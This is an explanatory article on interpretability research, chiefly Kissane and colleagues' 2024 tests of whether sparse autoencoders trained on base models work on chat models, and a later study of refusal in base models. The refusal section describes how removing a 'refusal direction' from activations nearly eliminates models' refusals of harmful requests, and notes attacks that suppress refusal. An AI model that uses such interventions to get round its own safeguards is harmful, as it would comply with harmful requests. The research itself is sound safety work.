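# Kissane et al. (2024) on whether sparse autoencoders transfer between base and chat models

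## What did Kissane and colleagues test, and did the autoencoders transfer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, and rewrites it as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because the parts often correspond to concepts that a person can name. In July 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They had trained SAEs on base models, which predict text, and on the chat models made from them by further training. They then swapped the SAEs between the two versions and measured how much worse they worked. In two of the three model families, the swapped SAEs did only a little worse on the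 main measure, though the drop was larger on others. The larger question is whether chat training builds new mechanisms inside a model or mostly changes how the model uses the ones it already has.

### Base models, chat models and directions

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions as if continuing an exam paper. In the second stage, developers train the same network further on instructions paired with good replies, and often on human judgements about which of two replies is better. This produces the chat model, which some developers label "instruct" or "IT". The two models have the same layers and number of parameters, and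 the chat model's weights start out as the base model's weights, so it makes sense to compare them at matching points inside the network.

The relevant part of the model here is the residual stream, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In Mistral 7B, the larger of the two models in which transfer worked, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*). The vector's value at one layer and one token is called an activation, and later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this vector.

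An activation of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions. For example, the further an activation extends along the direction for French text, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. These directions are hard to find. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated concepts. SAEs are designed to learn the directions from data, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance.

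### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Kissane and colleagues closely followed a training recipe that the AI company Anthropic had set out a few months earlier, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of strengths, one for each entry (or latent) in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ checks the activation for one pattern, the bias $b_e$ works as a threshold, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Most latents come out at exactly zero on any given token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that remain, each multiplied by its strength:

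$$\hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the learned directions. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the strength of each active latent, which keeps the number of active latents small. Without it, the network could activate thousands of latents at once and reconstruct almost anything, and the list of active latents would be uninformative. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the latent's direction, because otherwise the network could lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Anthropic also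 rescales the activations so that their average length is the square root of their dimension (64 for Mistral), which gives the same $\lambda$ the same effect in models of different sizes.

An SAE of this kind never reconstructs activations exactly, even on the model it was trained on. The L1 penalty pulls every latent's activation towards zero, so the SAE systematically underestimates these activations, a bias that Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage. Any test of transfer must therefore compare the transferred SAE with one trained on the target model, and Kissane and colleagues built their experiment around that comparison.

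### Why swap them, and how

An SAE learns its dictionary from the activations of one model at one layer. If chat tuning added a lot of new information to the residual stream along new directions, a dictionary learned from the base model would have no entries for it and would reconstruct the chat model's activations less accurately. So how well an SAE trained on one model reconstructs the other's activations roughly measures how much tuning changed the model's representations.

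The other reason is the cost of training SAEs. Each Mistral SAE was trained on 800 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report about 47 hours of training for SAEs on a late layer of Gemma-7B, a Google model of similar size, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. Each of these SAEs covers only one layer of one model. Developers fine-tune their models repeatedly, and if every new version needed new SAEs, the cost could be prohibitive.

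For each pair of models, Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the base model (the base SAE) and one on the chat model (the chat SAE), at the same point in the residual stream. For Mistral 7B, they used the input to layer 16, halfway through the model, and gave each SAE about 131,000 latents, or 32 per activation dimension. For Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they used the input to layer 13 and gave each SAE 32,768 latents. The SAEs failed to transfer in a third pair, the first version of Google's Gemma 2B.

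The two successful pairs differ in size and in how their developers tuned them. Jiang and colleagues made the Mistral chat model by fine-tuning on publicly available instruction data, and they describe it as a simple, preliminary demonstration. Qwen aligned the Qwen 1.5 chat models with DPO and PPO, two methods that train on human preferences. Two pairs are still few, but the result does not depend on a single tuning method.

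All the SAEs were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and the main tests used another 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the same corpus. The chat models received this text without the formatting that normally marks a user's turn. This keeps the comparison clean, because both SAEs and both models get the same kind of data, but it also means that the main tests did not cover chat models in conversation.

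### Three ways to score a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE can usually be made more accurate by letting L0 rise, so accuracy and L0 are hard to interpret separately.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A perfect copy scores 100%, and a reconstruction that always outputs the average activation scores 0%. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also lists the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Both measures treat every part of the activation alike, whether or not the model uses that part.

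CE loss recovered deals with use. Cross-entropy (CE) loss is the standard score for next-token prediction: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. To test an SAE, researchers splice it in. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see how far the loss rises. They then set this rise against the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

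$$\text{CE loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{SAE}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

The Mistral chat model has a loss of 1.70 on the Pile. The loss is 10.37 with the model's layer 16 activations set to zero, and 1.80 with the base SAE spliced in at that layer. The base SAE's score is therefore (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%. The chat SAE, which was trained on this model, scores 99.01%.

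Researchers still routinely use these measures. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports L0, the increase in loss, and the same fraction of loss recovered relative to zeroing the activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives explained variance less weight than the effect of splicing in the autoencoder.

### The results on the Pile

The full set of pairings follows. "Added loss" is the rise over the clean model.

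| Model tested | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Loss with SAE | Added loss | CE loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B base | chat | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B chat | chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B chat | base | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
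| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | base | 22 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 0.36 | 96.58% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | chat | 44 | 2.29 | 2.67 | 0.38 | 96.47% | 69.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | chat | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | base | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |

Measured by CE loss recovered, the SAEs transfer. Compared with the matched SAE, no swap lowers the score by as much as two percentage points, and three of the four either lower it by at most 0.2 points or raise it. Kissane and colleagues took this as suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar.

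The base SAEs transfer less well when measured by explained variance. In the Mistral chat model, explained variance falls from 69.2% with the chat SAE to 60.9% with the base SAE, and the squared error grows by about a quarter. In the Qwen chat model, explained variance falls from 76.1% to 59.2%. The base SAEs miss something in the chat models' activations, but what they miss matters little for predicting ordinary text.

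Transfer quality also depends on the direction. Moving the base SAE into the Mistral chat model raises the added loss only from 0.08 to 0.10. Moving the chat SAE into the Mistral base model raises it from 0.12 to 0.28, which is larger than the difference in clean loss between the two models (0.19). Base SAEs are not consistently more general, however. In Qwen, the chat SAE does almost as well on the base model as the base SAE does, and explained variance falls steeply when the base SAE moves to the chat model.

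Differences in sparsity also complicate the comparison. In the Mistral base model, the chat SAE activates only 72 latents per token, against 95 for the base SAE, which may partly explain its poor results. In the chat model, the base SAE has the advantage of activating more latents than the chat SAE, 126 against 101. It is hard to say how much this matters. In one of Anthropic's tests, on a small four-layer model, cutting L0 from 82 to 33 lowered the loss recovered from about 96% to 90%. But Anthropic also saw L0 drop by 30% between training runs whose reconstruction error differed by less than 1%. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per model, so we can't tell from their table how much two SAEs for the same model would differ by chance, and a gap of 0.02 in the loss may well be noise.

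The oddest result in the table is for the Qwen chat model, where the base SAE adds less loss than the chat SAE (0.24 against 0.43) even though it has fewer active latents and far worse explained variance. One possible explanation is that the base SAE leaves out some of what chat tuning added to the activations, and part of what it leaves out may be what hurts the chat model on raw text. Tuning made Qwen much worse at predicting the Pile, with a clean loss of 2.99 against 2.29 for the base model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma-7B. At one site their SAEs lowered the model's loss below its clean value, which they traced to a mismatch between their dataset and Gemma's pretraining data. On that dataset, replacing the activation with its average also improved the predictions.

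If that is right, CE loss recovered on the Pile is a lenient test of whether a base SAE works in a chat model, because the SAE can score higher by discarding the effects of chat tuning. A stricter test would use text that chat tuning helps the model predict.

### The check on chat data

Kissane and colleagues ran such a test on a small scale. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of requests for chat models, and generated replies with the Mistral chat model, always taking the most probable next token. They then spliced in each of the two SAEs trained on the Pile, only at the token positions of the reply.

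On the replies, the base SAE recovered 97.42% of the loss and the chat SAE 97.67% for Mistral, compared with 95.13% and 95.87% for Qwen. The base SAE trails the chat SAE in both models, as expected, and Qwen's strange reversal is gone. The gaps are still small. For Mistral, the base SAE added 0.33 to the loss and the chat SAE added 0.30. For Qwen, they added 0.69 and 0.58. Even with so few instructions, this is better evidence for transfer than the Pile results, because the chat model itself produced the text.

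Both SAEs got worse in absolute terms on chat text. On Mistral's replies, the chat SAE explained 54.4% of the variance and the base SAE 49.7%, compared with 69.2% and 60.9% on the Pile. Moving from web text to chat text lowered the chat SAE's explained variance by about 15 percentage points, and the base SAE explained about 5 points less than the chat SAE on the same replies. An SAE's training data seems to matter at least as much here as which of the two models it was trained on. Kissane and colleagues suggest that SAEs for chat models might benefit from some instruction data in training.

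Kissane and colleagues also spliced the SAEs in at the user's prompt, but they warn that loss there is hard to interpret because chat tuning does not train a model to predict what users write. The Mistral chat SAE scored 100.9%, so the model predicted the prompt slightly better with the SAE than without it. In Qwen, the base SAE scored 104% and the chat SAE only 78.3%. The Qwen scores fit the idea that a base SAE can improve predictions by removing some of what tuning added, though they hardly prove it.

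### Why the percentages sit so close to 100

The reply scores can also be high when the SAE greatly increases the loss. With the base SAE in place, the Mistral chat model's loss on its own replies triples from a clean value of 0.16 to 0.49, but the score is still above 97%. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85% and 61% for each token the model chose.

The zero baseline makes high scores easy to reach. Setting the residual stream to zero in the middle of the network erases everything the model has computed about the text so far. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each one the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37. Both the base and the chat model have this same loss on the Pile when the residual stream is zeroed. A score of 0% is therefore no better than guessing uniformly, and almost any reconstruction that keeps some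 information about the text scores near 100%. In the Mistral chat model, an SAE would have to raise the loss of 1.70 by nearly 0.9 before its score fell to 90%.

The same increase in loss can give very different scores on this scale, depending on where in the model the SAE sits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a clean loss of 1.97 for Pythia-2.8B, another open model. Zeroing its residual stream at layer 16 raises the loss to 11.68, while zeroing the output of that layer's MLP, one of the two components that write to the stream, raises it only to 2.01. An SAE that added 0.1 to the loss would therefore score about 99% on the residual stream and well below zero on the MLP.

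Leo Gao of OpenAI had raised the objection in April 2024, in the comments under *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' forum post announcing the gated-SAE paper. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure while explaining a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. Nanda replied that the zero baseline was "pretty sketchy" and that he preferred replacing activations with their average. Conmy was also critical of the baseline and said they had kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Gao proposed measuring how much less compute it would take to train a model as good as the one with the SAE spliced in. Gao and colleagues later applied this to their GPT-4 SAE. It scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE spliced in matched that of a model trained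 with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic for the residual stream and say that a fuller evaluation would measure the loss in effective compute. They did not run one, so it remains unclear how much capability the models lose with either SAE. This matters less for the narrower question of transfer. Within one model, changing the baseline rescales the scores but does not change which SAE scores higher, and the added losses in the table do not depend on a baseline. By added loss, the base SAE does slightly worse than the chat SAE in the Mistral chat model, while the chat SAE does much worse than the base SAE in the Mistral base model. Even good results on these measures are limited evidence of an SAE's usefulness. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats the balance of sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but insufficient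 test, because small gains on it need not make the latents more useful for interpreting a model.

Kissane and colleagues removed activations with outlier norms before calculating any of the figures above, on both the Pile and Alpaca. These vectors are far longer than average and occur mostly at the special token that opens a text. They make up less than 1% of activations, but an SAE trained on the other model reconstructs them so badly that the errors spread through the rest of the forward pass.

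## Where does transfer fail, and can it be repaired?

Kissane and colleagues excluded outlier activations because they would have dominated several of the scores. The base SAE's mean squared error in the Mistral chat model is about 724,000 with the outliers and 1,327 without them. In Gemma v1 2B, the SAEs fail to transfer even on ordinary tokens. A short extra round of training repairs the outlier problem, but they did not try it on Gemma v1 2B.

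### Outlier activations

Kissane and colleagues counted any rescaled activation above a set length as an outlier. For Mistral, the threshold was 200 and the average length was 64. They then checked which of 100,000 tokens from the Pile had outlier activations. In the table, BOS (beginning of sequence) is the special token that opens a text.

| Model | Threshold | Share of tokens | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
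| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | 50 | 0.05% | all BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% BOS, 71% others among the first ten positions |
| Mistral 7B base | 200 | 0.19% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral 7B chat | 200 | 0.22% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 300 | 0.19% | all BOS |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 300 | 0.19% | all BOS |

The outliers changed with chat tuning in two of the families. BOS tokens make up about 0.05% of all tokens in both Qwen models, so the chat model's extra outliers are early tokens that stayed below the threshold in the base model. In Mistral, newline outliers roughly doubled as a share of tokens.

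The chat SAE's error in the Mistral chat model is 1,054 with or without these vectors, but including them increases the base SAE's error more than 500-fold. Only 0.22% of tokens are responsible for that increase, so the average squared error on those tokens must be about 330 million. This corresponds to an error vector about 18,000 long, compared with a length of 64 for a typical activation in the model.

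The encoder formula suggests how this happens. The product $W_e x$ grows in proportion to the activation's length, while the threshold set by $b_e$ stays fixed. In a very long activation, even a slight accidental overlap with a latent's pattern can exceed the threshold, so a large number of latents switch on together. The L0 figures fit this explanation. Including the outliers raises the base SAE's average from 126 to 170 active latents per token, which implies an average of about 20,000 active latents per outlier. The same calculation for the Qwen chat model gives about half the dictionary.

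The effect on next-token loss is much smaller, because every token counts equally in that loss, however large its reconstruction error. In the Mistral chat model, CE loss recovered falls from 98.85% to 98.38%. The drop is larger in Qwen, from 97.64% to 93.08%, and the added loss nearly triples, from 0.24 to 0.70, as the errors spread to other tokens. Kissane and colleagues thought the outliers were rare enough to say that the SAEs mostly transfer, but they did not consider ignoring the outliers ideal.

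### What these tokens do

Researchers call the extreme values in these vectors massive activations. The tokens that carry them often serve as attention sinks, positions that later tokens attend to largely regardless of content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied massive activations in ten models and found that a single direction usually held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. When they replaced every activation's component along this direction with its overall average, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token position instead left the loss at 2.60. Llama's predictions depend on the long vector at the start of the text, but that vector is much the same in every text. Leaving such a token out of an SAE analysis therefore loses little information, as long as the original activation stays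 in place during the forward pass.

Including the filtered-out tokens can also make an SAE look far better than it is. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Kissane and colleagues' filtered scores, mostly between 50% and 76%, are lower but more informative.

Massive activations also distort SAE training. Across five models, when SAEs capped the number of active latents, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Kissane and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty. At least 95% of the top latents recurred with that design, so this problem probably didn't affect their dictionaries.

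Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on data that excluded the activations with the largest norms. In GPT-2, such an SAE reconstructed ordinary tokens as well as a standard one did, but when all tokens were included, the model's loss was 5.32 with this SAE and 4.11 with the standard one. So an SAE can fail on outliers even in the model it was trained on if its training data contained none. The base SAEs' failure on the chat models' outliers is therefore poor evidence that the models' ordinary representations have diverged.

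Developers of public SAE collections now routinely exclude these tokens. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues left special tokens out of their evaluations in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Including such tokens can make an SAE appear not to work at all. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that a *Qwen-Scope* SAE explained none of the variance over all tokens, but 76% once they dropped the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activation norms. Skipping only the first token is not always enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

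### Gemma v1 2B

Kissane and colleagues trained the Gemma SAEs on the input to layer 9, with 32,768 latents each. The scores below leave out the outliers.

| Model tested | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Loss with SAE | CE loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma v1 2B base | base | 39 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 95.63% | 77.6% |
| Gemma v1 2B base | chat | 6,928 | 2.11 | 98.30 | −832% | −266,213% |
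| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Both SAEs work well in their own models, so poor training does not explain the failure. A negative score for CE loss recovered means that the reconstruction raises the loss more than replacing the activations with zeros does. Zeroing Gemma's activations gives a loss of 12.45, which is again about the level of uniform guessing. A loss of 98.30 is far worse than guessing and corresponds to a typical probability of about 10⁻⁴³ for the correct token. The chat SAE, with a fifth of its dictionary active on every token, gives the model a strong but wrong signal. Negative explained variance means that the reconstruction has a larger error than always outputting the average activation would.

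The base SAE fails on the Gemma chat model's own replies as well as on web text. On replies to the Alpaca instructions, it raised the loss from 0.32 to 19.45, for a score of −54%.

Kissane and colleagues called Gemma v1 2B "unusually cursed" and credited an explanation to Tom Lieberum, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Lieberum had found that the base and chat weights differed much more in this model than in other fine-tuned models. This could plausibly break transfer, since larger changes to the weights can turn the directions along which the model stores information. But the evidence is a correlation that rests on one failed pair. Kissane and colleagues did not test the explanation by intervention, for example by blending the base and chat weights in different proportions and checking at what point the base SAE stopped working. They also did not explain why the weights had changed so much.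 Base SAEs do transfer in Gemma 2, so the problem does not affect the whole Gemma line.

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, compared activations instead of weights. They applied existing base SAEs for Gemma-2b (the same Gemma v1 model) and Mistral-7B to a version of Gemma tuned on Python code and a version of Mistral tuned on mathematics. Before using the SAEs, they measured the cosine similarity between the base and tuned models' activations on the same text. It averaged 0.965 for Mistral, corresponding to an angle of about 15 degrees, and 0.669 for Gemma, corresponding to about 48 degrees.

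The SAEs' performance followed the same pattern. The Mistral SAE added 0.15 to the loss in the base model and 0.16 in the maths model, while its explained variance fell from 68% to 58%. For Gemma, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21, and explained variance fell from 97% to −1,027%. Kutsyk and colleagues also checked whether individual latents were active on the same tokens in both versions. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents they sampled had correlations above 0.8, though they warn that this could be noise.

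Kutsyk and colleagues point out a confound in the Gemma result. The Python model started from Gemma's chat model, not the base model, so its distance from the base model includes the chat tuning that Kissane and colleagues had already found to break transfer. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of tuning on code. Cosine similarity also predicts the failure better than it explains it. An SAE's only input is the activation, so it is hardly surprising that it fails when the activations have turned by 48 degrees. In the comments, a former Google employee guessed that Google had distilled the Gemma models separately, training each to imitate a different larger model. That would account for the gap, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

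An SAE can fail to transfer even when two models represent similar concepts, because it depends on exact directions and the models may hold those concepts along directions that do not line up. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the first-generation Gemma 2B with its successor, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers paired latents that were active on the same tokens and measured how similar the two sets were geometrically. Latents for emotions scored 0.60, compared with 0.12 for random pairings, and latents for people and roles scored 0.66, compared with 0.15. Chat tuning may likewise have moved Gemma v1's directions without much changing what they represent, though reconstruction scores can't establish whether it did.

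### The last layer

Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers and warned that the results might differ at other layers, as they do in at least one model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained base and chat SAEs at six depths of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In the chat model, the two kinds of SAE performed almost identically from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE increased the loss much more than the chat SAE did, both on ordinary text and on the model's own replies.

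Qwen3-1.7B shows a weaker hint of the same thing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that *Qwen-Scope*'s base SAE for the last layer explained only 50% of the variance in the chat model. Without a score for the base model on the same prompts, it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to tuning. Interventions on the SAE's latents still had the intended effect in all 30 test cases. Poor transfer in the last layers would fit the idea that chat tuning mostly changes how a model uses its representations, because those layers are closest to the choice of the next token.

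### Repairing a base SAE

To deal with the outliers, Kissane and colleagues took the finished Mistral base SAE and continued training it on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens of the Pile. Training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million, or 160 times as many. They kept the learning rate and the L1 penalty and cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256. This was their first attempt, without any tuning of the settings. They did the same for Qwen with 2.5 million activations. These results include every token:

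| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Added loss | CE loss recovered | Explained variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.4% | 1,054 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 170 | 0.14 | 98.38% | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Mistral 7B | repaired base | 86 | 0.11 | 98.75% | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 28 | 0.43 | 95.73% | 76.2% | 198 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 46 | 0.70 | 93.08% | −160.2% | 67,934 |
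| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | repaired base | 28 | 0.39 | 96.06% | 74.2% | 215 |

The repair removes the outlier problem in both models. The repaired Mistral SAE comes close to the one trained from scratch and has fewer active latents. The repaired Qwen SAE adds slightly less loss than one trained from scratch.

The repair also reduces error on ordinary tokens. In the Mistral chat model, it lowers the base SAE's error on these tokens from 1,327 to 1,189, closing about half of the gap to the chat SAE. In Qwen, the error falls from 344 to 215, closing nearly 90% of the gap. A small amount of data was enough to supply much of what the base dictionaries were missing on this text. That fits better with modest changes to the models' representations than with entirely new ones, though the Pile may contain little of what chat tuning adds.

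Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the repaired SAEs' latents are as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch, and they note that the repaired SAEs would be less useful if their latents were less interpretable. They also did not try the repair on Gemma v1 2B. Kutsyk and colleagues cite the result as a sign that SAEs that do not transfer can be repaired with little compute, but the only SAEs repaired so far had already transferred on more than 99% of tokens.

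McDougall and colleagues still used this method to produce all their chat SAEs for Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They started from the base SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' replies to real users' prompts instead of on the Pile. They cite Kissane and colleagues' post as evidence that this preserves both reconstruction quality and interpretability, but Kissane and colleagues measured only reconstruction quality.

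## Do base models already refuse harmful requests?

Base and chat models have similar activations, and base models also refuse some harmful requests. In 2024 many researchers assumed that base models never refuse and that chat tuning creates the behaviour. That September, *Base LLMs refuse too*, a second forum post by Kissane and colleagues, reported that three base models refused about half of a set of harmful requests. In two of them, the refusals depended on the same direction in the residual stream as the chat model's refusals. The finding that base models refuse has held up, although refusal rates vary widely with the model and the wording. The shared direction has held up less well, since removing the base model's direction hardly reduces refusals in two of three chat models tested since.

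### The refusal direction

The direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They calculated $r$ at many layers and token positions and kept the version that affected refusal most. They removed the direction by subtracting each activation's component along $r$, so that no layer could use it. They added it by shifting the activations by $r$, which moves a harmless request's activations towards the average for harmful requests.

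In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing it cut refusals from 95% to 1%. Scores on most general benchmarks barely changed, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

The "refusal direction" is named for what happens when researchers change it, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might instead represent something like harm or danger. According to the review of research in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

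Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat models' refusal directions in four of the corresponding base models. Harmful requests produced activations that pointed along the direction and harmless requests did not, much as in the chat models. They concluded that chat tuning uses an existing representation for refusal, and stated that base models do not refuse. But a base model that only recognised harmful text would show the same pattern. Finding out whether base models also had a mechanism for refusal required checking whether they refuse and then intervening on them.

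### Three base models

Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a chat version of each (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they read some of the replies as a check.

On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90% and 3%. Base models often produce nonsense, and some of it could happen to open with an apology. If that were the main cause of the base models' refusals, they would have refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

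Adding the refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and also made them refuse harmless ones. Directions taken from the base and chat models both worked, and the replies differed only slightly. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction nearly eliminated the base models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues took this as evidence that chat tuning strengthens a mechanism these models already have.

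Removing the direction is a stricter test than adding it. Adding a large vector can cause a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, whereas removal shows whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on the direction.

LLaMA 1 failed this stricter test. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Adding a direction produced more refusals, but removing it did not stop them. The base model's replies were also short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralising explanations. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the stated reason is that the model doesn't understand the request or can't do the task.

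One possible explanation is that they removed the wrong direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. Refusals on safety grounds clustered together, separately from refusals in which the model claims to lack an ability. If LLaMA 1 mostly refuses by claiming inability, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could miss much of what drives its refusals. Kissane and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it.

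Kissane and colleagues were not the first to find base models that refuse, as they acknowledged in a note added soon after publication. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had already tested two base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The remaining answers could have been nonsense rather than refusals, but according to the note, one of that paper's authors confirmed to Kissane and colleagues that the models do refuse.

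Qi and colleagues also started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", which reduced harmful answers to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. A base model can finish a refusal once it has begun, since most text that opens with an apology and a "cannot" doesn't go on to comply. In the chat versions of both models, the next-token probabilities on harmful answers differed from the base model's mainly at the first few tokens. Much of the visible effect of safety tuning on these models is to make the opening words of a refusal more likely.

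### Were these really base models?

Commenters under the post doubted that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 had learned only from ordinary internet text. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that includes synthetic text written by Qwen models and, as with previous Qwen models, instruction data. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Both models came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their web data could contain ChatGPT's refusals.

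Another hint is that the Qwen base model handled the special formatting that marks turns in Qwen's chats well, while the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's chat formatting.

If the objection is right, a direction shared by the base and chat versions of Qwen might show only that pretraining had already included some chat tuning. Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their limitations. Later work confirms that pretraining data can have such an effect. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, this lowered the success rate of attacks on the base models from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% with a variant of the method.

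LLaMA 1 provides the best evidence against the ChatGPT part of the objection. All the web scrapes in its training data predate November 2022, and the other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the data and are unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. A model can therefore learn to refuse without being trained on ChatGPT's output. But removing the direction failed in LLaMA 1, so its results support the claim that base models refuse but not the claim that tuning strengthens the same mechanism. The evidence for the second claim comes entirely from the two models whose pretraining data is in doubt.

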